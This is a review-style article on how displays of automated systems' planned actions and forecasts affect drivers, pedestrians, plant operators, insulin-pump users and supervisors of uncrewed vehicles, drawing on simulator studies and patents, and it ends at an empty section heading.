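A car's software has to detect what is around it, predict how other road users will move, and plan its own manoeuvre. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues treat these as three separate things a display can show. The planned manoeuvre usually appears as a line or ribbon along the road, on a screen or projected on the windscreen so that it seems to lie on the road. A spoken or written message can also announce a lane change or a stop and give the reason.

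Showing the predicted movement of other people also helps, because it reveals an assumption behind the car's plan. For example, the display might show a cyclist carrying straight on while the driver can see the cyclist looking over a shoulder and drifting left. The car's own path may look sensible, but it depends on a prediction the driver has reason to doubt.

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has used most of these forms. Google Design describes a passenger screen that draws the car's trajectory as a green path and shows pedestrians and cyclists in more detail than other vehicles. Fortune (2017) reported that when a Waymo minivan stopped for someone about to cross, it highlighted the crosswalk on its screen and displayed the message "yielding to pedestrians". The message gave the reason for a stop that passengers could already feel.

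Waymo's newest cabin seems to put less emphasis on the driving. *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens whose contents depend on where people sit. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets the full controls, while the other screens may show a simple trip status or a media player. A Calm Mode dims the screen and shows very little trip information. The announcement does not mention a planned path.

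Riders can also talk to an assistant based on Google's Gemini model and ask for the car to pull over. The assistant can recommend a coffee shop, but it has no access to real-time driving data, so it presumably can't explain why the car just braked. This may be a reasonable choice, since riders can't drive the car anyway.

Companies have also tried several signals for people outside the car. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) found no industry standard. Ford had a blinking screen above the windscreen, Drive.ai put text on the sides of its vehicles, and Uber was exploring lights, sounds and possibly a projection. Waymo later began using the lighted dome on the roof of its cars, at first with two messages, according to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*. The dome can also warn other road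 users that a rider is getting out (Waymo, 2023), which shows the rider's intention rather than the car's.

### Does the driver take over sooner?

The best evidence that a display can speed up intervention comes from *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), a simulator experiment at the Technical University of Munich. Fifty-two people supervised a partially automated car in a city. The automation failed twice, once in controlling speed and once in steering, without prompting the driver to intervene. One group saw graphics on the windscreen, placed where the information applied, and the other had a baseline display.

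Drivers with the windscreen graphics took over significantly sooner and crashed less often. Among those who avoided a crash, takeover quality was the same in both groups. Many people crashed with either display, and the researchers concluded that partially automated city driving needs some other fallback.

This is a safety gain, but it is hard to say how much of it came from showing the next manoeuvre, because the graphics presented driving-related information in general. Drivers who had them also spent less of their time looking at the instrument panel, so some may have reacted sooner because their eyes were already on the road.

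A drawn plan would also help with only some failures. If the software has missed a parked van, the driver can see the planned path running straight through it before the car gets there. But if the plan is correct and the steering doesn't respond, the path looks fine until the car leaves it. A picture of the plan at Strasbourg would have had the same weakness.

Reacting quickly is not always enough, because people may take control without understanding the traffic around them or the reason for the request, as *ELI*, a paper on a conversational interface for drivers, points out. Sometimes they shouldn't take control at all. *Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya and Bengler, 2023) cites earlier studies in which many drivers felt an urge to intervene although the car could stop safely by itself. Such drivers may need to see that the car is going to stop, much as the pilots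 approaching New York needed to see that they would meet their altitude without air brakes.

After a takeover request sounds, the amount of information on the windscreen becomes a problem. Chen, Li and Chen (2026), in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, showed 21 drivers videos in which the request came 7 seconds before a possible collision. In some videos, the warning, the reason and the recommended manoeuvre appeared together. In others, the warning came first, the reason followed after 1.5 seconds and the manoeuvre after 3 seconds.

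With the staged version, drivers looked at fewer points, for less time each, and their eyes made shorter jumps. They also rated it as more usable. Chen and colleagues interpret the eye movements as a sign of more orderly attention, but acknowledge that drivers may have looked at fewer points partly because there was less to see. Nobody in the experiment took over. Staging also has a drawback that the eye tracker couldn't measure, which is that a driver who waits for the recommended lane change has only 4 of the 7 seconds left to make it.

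### When the graphics compete with the road

Windscreen displays keep a driver's eyes on the road, but people can look straight at something and not notice it. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, trace the evidence back to a NASA experiment with pilots. Those using a head-up display took longer to respond to an aircraft taxiing onto their runway than those using ordinary instruments, and two of the eight pilots never noticed it. The experiment was too small for statistical analysis, but Wickens and Long later found the same delay in a more powerful study that used identical symbols in both display positions.

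A graphic's effect on attention seems to depend on what it depicts. In two recent studies that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard review, drivers were less likely to miss pedestrians or braking cars when the display drew boxes around those hazards. In aviation, by contrast, a tunnel drawn in the air to show pilots where to fly seemed to make them more likely to miss unexpected events. This may be because the tunnel holds pilots' attention but doesn't correspond to anything in the outside world.

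A planned path on a windscreen is somewhat like that tunnel, although it follows a real road. The aviation results may not carry over to cars, because a pilot mostly looks at sky, while a driver has to watch fast-moving traffic. But Chen and colleagues cite a study by Smith and others in which some drivers kept looking at the graphics in an emergency instead of the hazard. It would therefore be sensible to test drawn paths with hazards both on and off the path.

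### Before the manoeuvre or after it

People can prepare for a manoeuvre if the car announces it first, whereas an explanation afterwards can only help them understand it. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches with 32 people in a simulator at the University of Michigan. Each person took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes in a driverless car. On each drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as slowing for an oversized vehicle or changing its route.

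On one drive, the car gave no explanation. On another, a recorded voice announced each action and its reason 7 seconds in advance. On a third, the voice gave both within a second after the car acted. On a fourth, the voice gave the reason and asked for permission.

People trusted the car most when the voice gave its explanation in advance. They trusted it significantly more than when the voice was silent (p = 0.013) or explained afterwards (p = 0.018). When Du and colleagues averaged the early and late explanations, they found no significant gain over silence, so giving reasons was not enough by itself. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four drives.

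People rated their trust lower when the car asked for permission than when it announced the action, and they thought the car that asked was less intelligent. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, the two placed about equally.

The drives contained different events, so some of the difference in trust may come from what happened on the road. For instance, a truck stopped abruptly on the drive with late explanations, but nothing similar happened on the drive with early ones. The participants also followed an instruction not to take control, so the experiment can't show whether an early announcement helps a driver intervene.

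According to Du and colleagues, a 2015 experiment by Koo and others gave drivers advance messages that covered the car's action, the reason for it, or both. Drivers who heard both drove most safely and those who heard only the action drove least safely, but those who heard only the reason felt most positive. A display that shows "braking" without the reason may be a poor compromise, and asking drivers which message they like would not reveal this.

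### Trust is not the same as readiness

Most research on passengers measures their feelings, which is reasonable for people who can't intervene. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) tested displays on 280 people with a simulation and on 238 with a video recorded on a real road. Seeing the car's planned path increased participants' trust, and seeing the predicted paths of other road users made them feel safer.

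Showing other people's predicted paths can also increase cognitive load, as it did in an earlier comparison summarised by Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*. A passenger might find a busy picture reassuring and still have to work harder to read it.

The 2026 study followed 74 people online for three days. Its display had 16 adjustable settings, including whether to show the planned path and how large and transparent to make it. Some people saw a design by experts, some made their own, some had a program that changed the settings after each round of ratings, and some saw no visualisation. After the first day, a program kept adjusting the display for about half of those who had one, while the rest kept their first design.

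Continued adjustment improved every rating, including trust, predictability and perceived safety. On the first day, though, ratings were similar across all the conditions, so having a display made little visible difference. Each condition had only about a dozen people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Ratings may also have risen later partly because people liked seeing the display change in response to their ratings.

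A more basic problem with tuning a display this way is that a program searching for the highest trust score will settle on whatever raises trust, whether or not the car is trustworthy. The harm may be small for a passenger but serious for a driver who has to supervise the car.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019), drivers followed a trailer using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. The trailer braked hard and changed lanes 3.2 seconds later, revealing a stopped vehicle. Drivers who trusted the system more were slower to intervene, and trust was related to whether they crashed.

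A display can prompt drivers to act sooner yet lower their trust in the car, so measuring only trust can make it look like a failure. In a study by Helldin and others, cited by Colley and colleagues, drivers who saw bars indicating how uncertain the automation was took control sooner than drivers without the bars, but trusted the car less.

The Munich drivers, by contrast, trusted their car more and also took over sooner, so a display can improve both. But neither experiment isolated the effect of showing a planned manoeuvre. The evidence for drawing the path itself is mostly about trust and comfort, and it doesn't establish that drivers who feel better informed will brake earlier.

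### Should the sign say "Walk"?

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that drove past when he tried to cross his street at a marked crosswalk. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) recounts that he would step out, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. A sign on the car seems an obvious remedy, because there is no driver to make eye contact with.

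Simple tests support the idea. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 153 people answered questions about crossing in front of a driverless car. The share who said they would wait for it to stop completely fell from 41 to 30 per cent when the car had a sign. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2021 virtual-reality experiment by Bindschädel and others in which 51 people crossed a single lane. They crossed earlier and felt safer when the cars had signs. When only some cars had signs, people became more cautious around the cars without them.

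A street with more than one lane is harder, because a sign on one car doesn't reliably show what the next car will do. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street in front of two lanes of cars moving at 14 kilometres per hour. In every trial, only the cars in one lane gave way. Some cars had no sign, some had a sign describing what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had a sign with an instruction for the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop").

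The table shows how long people waited and how much time they left between clearing the near lane and the next car's arrival. Ye and colleagues class a gap under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

| Signs on the cars | Average wait | Average gap in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Description, near lane only | 8.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Instruction, near lane only | 7.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
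| Descriptions in both lanes | 15.0 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Instructions in both lanes | 13.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| One kind in each lane | 13.4 to 14.2 seconds | 1.2 to 1.4 seconds |

People waited 3 or 4 seconds less with signs in one lane, but their safety margin shrank by nearly a second. When both lanes had signs, they waited longer than with no signs and still left a smaller gap. Mixing the two kinds was worst for safety, which is a good argument for a common standard.

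The signs also drew people's eyes to the wrong lane. Before crossing, people spent 17 per cent of their car-watching time looking at the far lane when no cars had signs. When only the far-lane cars had signs, this rose to 34 per cent for descriptions and 27 per cent for instructions.

The most misleading combination was a yielding car in the far lane with a "Walk" sign and an unmarked car in the near lane that was not going to stop. It misled 24 of the 45 people, while a "Braking" sign in the same place misled 5. People counted as misled if they looked at the near-lane cars and waited for less time than thresholds derived from comparable crossings without the misleading sign, whether or not a car hit them.

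The message "Walk" is advice about crossing the whole street, but the car displaying it controls only one lane. "Braking" describes only that car, which probably reminds people to check the others, although it is closer to a status display than a forecast. "Stopping for you" would announce the car's next action, but it could still mislead if it wasn't clear which pedestrian it was for.

These results come from a deliberately difficult case. The participants were 20 to 28 years old, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport. Even so, participants with more trust in automated cars or their signs were more likely to have a serious conflict in the near lane, while those who understood the signs better were less likely to. Ye and colleagues also found that participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the other kind of sign.

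## Do forecasts help people who run plants and watch over equipment?

Forecasts seem to help people react sooner to trouble in a plant or an engine, but there is little evidence that forecasts help them work out what has gone wrong. Two experiments timed people with and without predicted alarms, and the predictions saved about 20 seconds in one and 30 in the other. Researchers have done much less to test displays of a plant controller's planned actions.

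### Why slow plants are hard to anticipate

A pedestrian may have three or four seconds to judge a car, while a control-room operator often has many minutes. But the plant also takes many minutes to respond to anything the operator does. *Model Predictive Control* (Seborg et al., 2011) gives numbers for a simple process with a delay. The numbers have no units, so suppose the input is a steam valve and the output is a temperature. If the operator opens the valve by one step, the temperature doesn't change for three minutes. It has risen by 1.9 degrees after 10 minutes and by 4.2 after half an hour, and it levels off after about 78 minutes, 5 degrees above where it started.

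An operator who sees no change after three minutes may open the valve another step. The temperature then passes 5 degrees after 15 minutes and keeps climbing towards 10.

Extending the trend doesn't help here, even if the operator leaves the valve at one step. At three minutes the trend is flat, as if the valve had done nothing. A minute later the temperature is up by 0.32 degrees, and a straight line at that rate gives a rise of about 18 degrees by the end of the hour, compared with an actual rise of 4.9 degrees. Some equipment responds in the wrong direction at first. When operators add cold water to the steam generator of a nuclear plant, the measured level can drop before it rises, because steam bubbles in the water collapse.

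Experienced operators learn how their plant tends to behave. In the early 1980s, Clark, Banks and colleagues argued in *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms* that an operator's performance mostly reflects how well he or she anticipates. They wanted to give every operator that ability with a predictor display driven by fast-time simulation, which the nuclear industry had not yet explored. But each plant would need its own model, because reactors differ by type, manufacturer and age. Engineers also did not fully know how all the important quantities in a plant affect one another.

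### What the plant will do and what the controller will do

A forecast of the process shows where the temperature will go if nobody touches the valve, while a preview of the controller shows how the automation is about to move the valve. Many older controllers can't provide such a preview because they respond to the present error and store no future moves. Model predictive control can, because it works out a series of moves in advance. According to Seborg and colleagues, a survey counted more than 4,500 installations of it by the end of 1999, mostly in oil refineries and petrochemical plants.

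At every step, typically once a minute, the controller predicts each output with a formula like this:

ŷ(k+j) = ŷ°(k+j) + S₁Δu(k+j−1) + S₂Δu(k+j−2) + … + SⱼΔu(k)

k is the present step and j is the number of steps ahead. ŷ° is the forecast if the valve stays where it is, including the delayed effects of earlier actions. Each Δu is a valve change the controller might make, and Sᵢ is how much a one-step change alters the output i steps later. The controller searches for the series of changes that brings the output to its target without breaking any limits or moving the valve too sharply.

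Suppose the target in the steam example is a rise of 5 degrees. Opening the valve by one step eventually achieves this, but takes 57 minutes to raise the temperature by 4.86 degrees. A faster plan is to open the valve by two steps and close it by one step 10 minutes later, which raises the temperature by 4.86 degrees in 13 minutes. The table gives the temperature rise, in degrees, with and without the planned closing.

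| Minutes from the start | Valve left open by two steps | Valve closed by one step at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 9.8 | 5.0 |

An operator who watches only the status display will see the controller cut the steam at 10 minutes, when the temperature is still 1.3 degrees too low, which looks like a fault. A forecast of the process alone could make things worse during the first 10 minutes, because it shows the temperature heading for almost twice the target. The operator has the same reason to intervene as the pilots at CAMRN, who saw that they were too high and reached for the air brakes. A display that includes the planned steam cut shows that the temperature will level off and why the steam has to be cut early.

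However, the previewed moves can change, because the controller carries out only the first one, then takes new measurements and recalculates the whole series. The patent *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same* gives a typical figure of 60 to 120 future moves for one variable, of which the controller uses one and discards the rest. In the example, the controller will recalculate the valve's closing move about ten times before it is due, and may reschedule or drop it. The later moves still matter, because opening the valve by two steps would be a mistake without a plan to close it again.

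The controller also corrects its forecast, often by shifting the whole forecast by the difference between the latest measurement and its predicted value. If the temperature is 0.4 degrees lower than predicted, every predicted value drops by 0.4 degrees. A display could show this correction too. An operator who saw it growing hour after hour would have good reason to doubt the model, and therefore the preview.

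### What refinery operators saw

Operators of these controllers have long had forecasts on their screens, but in a form that is hard to use. *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reproduces a page for one temperature in a refinery. The present value is 579.3, the predicted value 579.36, the "future" value 579.38 and the steady-state value 581.36. These four values are among about thirty entries on the page, which also include scaling factors and error weights. The page doesn't show when the temperature will reach 581.36 or which valves will move to take it there. A controller of this kind regulated 20 to 30 such quantities with 6 to 8 valves.

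Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002), in *The MPC elucidator*, studied how people worked with these screens and found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it. Their redesign replaced many of the numbers with small gauges, each a line with marks for the limits and a circle for the current value. An arrow means that the controller is maximizing or minimizing that quantity, so the operator can see which way the quantity is likely to move.

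Three of the designers, Jamieson, Guerlain and Bullemer, also patented a gauge for Honeywell (*Process variable gauge interface and methods regarding same*). The matrix patent puts gauges beside a table showing how strongly each valve affects each controlled quantity. The gauges can show predicted values, and a scroll bar moves the whole display forwards or backwards in time.

The matrix display also has a counter. It takes the number of valves that are free to move and subtracts the number of quantities that the controller is holding at a target or that have reached a limit. If the result is negative, the controller no longer has enough valves to keep everything in range, and the counter's background turns purple. The color warns operators that a quantity may have to go out of range, but it does not show when.

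Guerlain and colleagues presented the Elucidator as a design case study and argued that it could improve operators' understanding of the automation. About two decades later, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues reported in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* that companies had installed it less widely than expected, and that many of the original problems remained in commercial products. Controllers had also grown larger. One at a refinery in Burnaby, Canada, has more than 100 variables, each with a measured value, a target and two limits, so someone may need to look at over 400 curves when something goes wrong at the plant.

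Elnawawi and colleagues describe a common way for the controller to become baffling. An operator narrows the limits on one variable for a few days because an instrument is giving trouble, and then nobody remembers to widen them. The controller now has one fewer valve to work with, and it may start cutting the plant's feed rate to keep everything else in range. In their simplest example, with only two valves, adding one limit reverses the direction in which the controller would move a valve. A preview of the falling feed rate would warn the operator, but it wouldn't show that a forgotten limit on another variable was the cause.

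Their own displays focus on that cause. They rearrange the table to separate the variables that are at a limit from those that are free to move, and use colour so that engineers don't have to read every number. The calculation behind the table covers only the plant's eventual steady state, so engineers can see where the controller is heading and which limits are responsible, but not how long it will take to get there.

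Operators can turn these controllers off, and may do so when a move confuses them. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions*, cite earlier work by Forbes and others, which reported that operators did this because the controller's move was often different from the one they would have made, or because they did not understand it. *Switching off*, an article in the trade magazine The Chemical Engineer, points out that the controller may be right, in which case the operator needs training, or it may lack information the operator has. The article recommends sitting down with shift operators at the design stage and asking how they run the unit by hand.

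In some plants, the operator makes the final decision on each control action. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes control-room operators who check the controller's proposals and then carry them out themselves. For these operators, the preview is a recommendation that they need to understand before acting on it.

Ranjan and Kaisare wrote in 2020 that few studies had tried to measure the difficulties operators have with these controllers. To measure them, they built a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator and a screen that lists the controller's actions in a table. The simulator records every click and can be used with eye trackers. An obvious experiment would be to replace the table with a drawing of the planned moves and count how often people switch the controller off when it is right and when it is wrong.

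### The dotted line on an insulin app

Many people with type 1 diabetes use a predictive controller. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a program adjusts an insulin pump based on a forecast of glucose levels. It uses a forecast because insulin injected under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, so a dose given only after glucose was high would always come too late.

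Loop, an open-source app, draws its forecast as a dashed line that continues the glucose graph for several hours. It combines the recent trend with the insulin already given and the carbohydrates the user has entered. Loop calculates the line as if the pump will return to its scheduled background rate, so the forecast leaves out extra insulin that Loop has yet to give.

If the line climbs from 140 milligrams per decilitre to 220, the program will respond to that forecast by giving more insulin, so glucose may not reach 220. A user who takes the line literally and injects an extra dose as well could end up with dangerously low glucose. This is the steam valve problem again, with the user in the operator's place. The line will also be inaccurate if the user forgets to enter a meal.

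Other systems show less. The Control-IQ program on Tandem's insulin pumps acts on a half-hour forecast, but the pump's symbols show only whether it is currently raising, reducing or stopping insulin. This status display avoids the misunderstanding, but the user can't see the forecast.

### The Early Warning experiment

The most careful test of forecasts in process control covered only forecasts of alarms, not of the controller's plans. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested Early Warning, a program that estimates when an alarm will go off and lists it in advance. They recruited 61 chemical engineering students to watch over a simulated depropaniser, a refinery column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones.

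The students had two monitors. One showed a diagram of the unit with 23 measurements, and clicking on a measurement showed a graph of its last 20 seconds. The other showed alarms, which the designers had set on eight of the measurements. With Early Warning, the second monitor had an extra panel for alarms that were about to happen, such as a high temperature at the top of the column within the next 12 seconds.

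Each student diagnosed three faults with the predictions and three without, and the order of the two sets was random. The students did not know that the first fault in each set was practice. They could answer at any time by choosing a cause from a list. A correct cause scored 1, a wrong cause in the right part of the unit scored 0.5, and anything else scored 0. Adhitya and colleagues did not reveal that the study was about the predictions.

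Over the four faults that counted, the program predicted 19 alarms, on average 28 seconds ahead. The mean time to a diagnosis fell from 144 seconds to 124, and the median from 126 to 101. The difference in times was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Mouse clicks suggest that students were faster because of the head start. When the pump that returns liquid to the column began to fail, the warning came after 10 seconds and the first alarm after 24. With predictions, 17 students opened the relevant graph, eight of them before the alarm. Across all the faults, students who used the warnings opened the graph an average of 14 seconds before the alarm, so they used about half the time available.

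Accuracy did not improve. The average score was 0.65 with the predictions and 0.70 without, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

| Fault | Head start on the first alarm | Score with predictions | Score without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing reflux pump | 14 seconds | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Loss of hot oil | 12 seconds | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Loss of feed | 31 seconds | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
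| Fouled condenser | 15 seconds | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

Adhitya and colleagues then divided the students by total score. The best third scored 0.94 with and without the predictions, and were 14 seconds faster with them. The weakest third were 12 seconds faster with the predictions, but their score fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

The decline among the weakest students is worrying enough to test again, but it isn't established. Students in the top group had scored at least 3.5 out of 4 over the whole experiment, so their accuracy could hardly have differed between the conditions. Going by the published averages, the middle third scored about 0.7 in both conditions, so the weakest students account for practically all of the overall drop. The paper gives no significance test for their decline. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations suggests that chance would produce a difference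 this large about one time in twenty, and the researchers formed the groups only after seeing the scores.

### Earlier information is the same information

Adhitya and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of improvement. The warnings contain the same information that the alarms would have given a little later, so people reason the same way and reach the same answer sooner.

For example, losing the hot oil that heats the column sets off the same three alarms, in the same order, as a fouled reboiler (the heater at the bottom). To tell the two faults apart, a student has to check the flow of hot oil, which is zero only in the first. That flow has no alarm, so the program never predicts anything about it, and its warnings don't help a student who doesn't think to check.

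The weakest students may also have checked less. With the predictions they made 3.8 clicks per fault instead of 5.75, and 70 per cent of those clicks went to measurements with alarms, up from 56. The display focused their attention, as it was partly meant to, but it may also have encouraged them to answer from the list of alarms before looking for anything that would rule out their first idea. Adhitya and colleagues suspect that the students traded accuracy for speed, as people often do. They had told the students to be both fast and accurate, without saying which mattered more.

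At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators had time but still reached the wrong conclusion. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but the operators believed the valve was closed and the water level was too high. They discounted conflicting gauge readings and then overrode an emergency pump. Seeing the same readings earlier probably would not have changed their minds, and a forecast that assumed the valve was closed would also have been wrong.

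Extra messages can also be a burden. Two operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before an explosion in 1994, or about one every 2.3 seconds. Listing each alarm both in advance and when it happened would have made their screen harder to read. Early Warning keeps the list shorter by replacing each prediction with the real alarm when it arrives, but it was tested only on faults that set off eight alarms or fewer.

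More than three quarters of the students rated the predictions as helpful. The predictions did speed up diagnosis, but the students couldn't act on their diagnoses in this experiment, so it is impossible to tell how much saving 20 seconds matters. It may matter very little in a process that takes 78 minutes to settle. Adhitya and colleagues suggest letting people correct the fault and measuring how long the plant stays in an abnormal state, which would count a quick wrong diagnosis as a failure. They also suggest testing working operators, who know their plant better than the students did but look after far more of it.

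### Predicted faults in aircraft equipment

NASA tested a similar idea on equipment faults in aircraft. Trujillo, Bruneau and Press, in *Predictive Information*, asked 12 people, six of them private pilots, to watch over simulated fuel, engine and heat-exchanger systems while using a joystick to keep a moving target centred. In some runs, a countdown showed the time left before a reading reached its alert range. It appeared either at the end of an alert message or next to the gauge.

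People noticed the fault after 33 seconds with a countdown and 64 seconds without one. The fastest faults reached the alert range in 39 seconds, so a countdown could help someone notice a fault before the alarm. People with the countdown also started the corrective checklist about 30 seconds sooner.

The countdown again did not improve diagnosis overall. Accuracy depended on a complex combination of factors, including the design of the gauges and whether the person was a pilot. The countdown's position made little difference overall, and people liked the two positions about equally. The conditions favored the countdown, because every prediction was correct and people knew that each run would contain a fault.

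An earlier experiment examined what pilots do with more time. *Pilot performance with predictive system status information* (Trujillo, 1997) compared no prediction, a message that a reading was moving abnormally, and a countdown. The faults would reach the alert range after 1, 5 or 15 minutes, or after the flight ended. *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information* (Trujillo, 1998) reports that pilots with predictions got out the checklist, descended, diverted and declared emergencies earlier.

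The faults described in the 1998 paper show how much depends on the length of the warning. In one, cabin pressure was falling on a transatlantic flight at 37,000 feet. The pilot could prevent the alert by descending to 10,000 feet, but this took four and a half minutes, so five minutes' notice was just enough and one minute was too little. In another, the cargo hold was overheating, and a pilot who used the fire extinguisher early could keep the temperature from ever reaching the level that triggers the fire warning.

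But predictions did not make the work feel easier for the 12 airline pilots in this study. They rated their workload at 28 out of 100 without predictions, 43 with the message about an abnormal reading and 40 with the countdown. Only the difference between 28 and 43 was statistically significant, and each group had just four pilots. In the later study, however, people reported less workload with predictions.

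A difference in procedures may explain the contrast. Airline pilots have a checklist for an alert but none for a reading that will cause an alert in seven minutes, so over the Atlantic they had to decide for themselves whether to turn back, divert or wait. When asked what they were concentrating on, pilots without predictions mostly named the aircraft's position, while those with predictions more often named fuel, alternative airports and other planning. The situation may have required this extra work. In the later study, the response to a predicted fault was simply to follow a checklist.

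### The past may help almost as much

Some of the benefit may come from seeing how a process has been changing. Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001), in *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*, had people detect and handle faults in a simulated power plant. Displays that showed information over time cut response times significantly, with or without a prediction. Clark and colleagues had already noted that operators do much better when they can see the past course of what they are controlling.

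A graph of the past is easier to produce than a forecast and needs no model of the plant. People can extend the curve by eye, which works well for a steady drift but badly in the first minutes after a change, as in the steam example. The graph also can't show that a controller is about to reverse a valve. Experiments that compare a forecast only with a display of present values will therefore overstate the forecast's value. The students in Adhitya and colleagues' study had graphs in both conditions, though these went back only 20 seconds.

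Forecasts may help most when the operator has little experience to draw on. Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988), in *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid*, tested five displays with operators of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's research reactor. The displays showed different combinations of current power, its rate of change and its predicted course. The trials showed a benefit, and Lau and colleagues concluded that predictive displays would be particularly useful for operations that a crew seldom carries out. This is plausible because an operator who makes the same power change every week already knows how the reactor will respond. The evidence is also valuable because it comes from a real reactor, while most of the other results come from simulators.

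It is still unclear where the forecast should appear. Early Warning kept it on the alarm screen, away from the diagram of the plant. Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, studied predictions shown within the plant diagram. An operator could then see which pump or tank a prediction concerns without matching a code on one monitor to a symbol on another. The patent *Operator Console with Dynamic Future Representations for Processing Equipment* proposes a console that shows the predicted states of many pieces of equipment together.

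Recent work mostly addresses forecasts in control rooms indirectly. In *Every Move You Make*, Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026) found that predictions helped people control a remote robot only when the display also showed how uncertain the predicted path was. A countdown such as "1:20" does not show uncertainty. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) proposes using operators' gaze to judge what they already know about the plant and managing alarms accordingly. The same method could suit predicted alarms. If an operator has been studying a rising temperature, the system could hold back the warning about it and show one for a tank that nobody has looked at.

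## What do supervisors of uncrewed vehicles gain from projected outcomes?

People who supervise uncrewed vehicles tend to make better decisions when they can see more about a proposed plan, but it is hard to attribute much of the gain to projected outcomes. A projected outcome is a forecast of what a plan will achieve, such as when a drone will arrive and how much fuel it will have left. Most experiments added this forecast in addition to the reasons for the plan, often with a statement of what was uncertain. The few that added it separately had mixed results.

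### One person and several vehicles

In the United States, one person may not fly more than one small civil drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, said the military also needed at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft. But one DARPA programme had shown that a single commander could supervise several cooperating aircraft, even in trials without communications or GPS. Another DARPA programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (2017) cites an estimate that one operator can manage four or five vehicles with a lot of automation.

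Supervisors usually have other work too. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), participants watched camera images from two self-driving ground vehicles and took over when one needed help with an obstacle. They also had to flag yellow vehicles along the route and count people and objects in photographs.

As the number of vehicles grows, supervisors no longer have time to choose every route. A planning agent, a program that matches vehicles to jobs, proposes a plan, and the supervisor accepts, changes or rejects it. The supervisor may accept a bad plan or reject a good one, so a useful display has to reduce both errors. A display that only makes supervisors trust the agent more will lead them to reject fewer good plans but accept more bad ones.

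### What, why and what next

Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divide what an operator may need to know about an agent into three levels:

1. What the agent is doing: its state, its goal and the action it proposes.
2. Why it proposes this: its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
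3. What it expects to result: the predicted consequences, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in both.

Suppose an agent proposes sending a drone to search a stretch of coast. At the first level, the display shows the drone and its route. At the second, it shows that the agent chose this drone because it is the nearest one with an infrared camera. At the third, it adds a forecast that the drone will arrive in 6 minutes and finish the search 20 minutes later. A supervisor who needs an answer within 15 minutes can see from the third level that the plan is too slow, even though the route and the reasons look sensible.

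The first level shows a plan and the third shows a forecast, much like the magenta and green lines on NASA's cockpit display. For a team of vehicles, Chen and colleagues suggest a timeline with a row for each vehicle, showing how long each part of the plan will take. They also describe a fuel display made of small blocks, which shows whether a new plan would take fuel below the refuelling line. They put the fuel display under the second level because it explains the choice of vehicle, but it is also a forecast, so the boundary between reasons and outcomes is not always clear.

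The levels do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. They also expect more information to lower trust in an unreliable agent.

### Adding one level at a time

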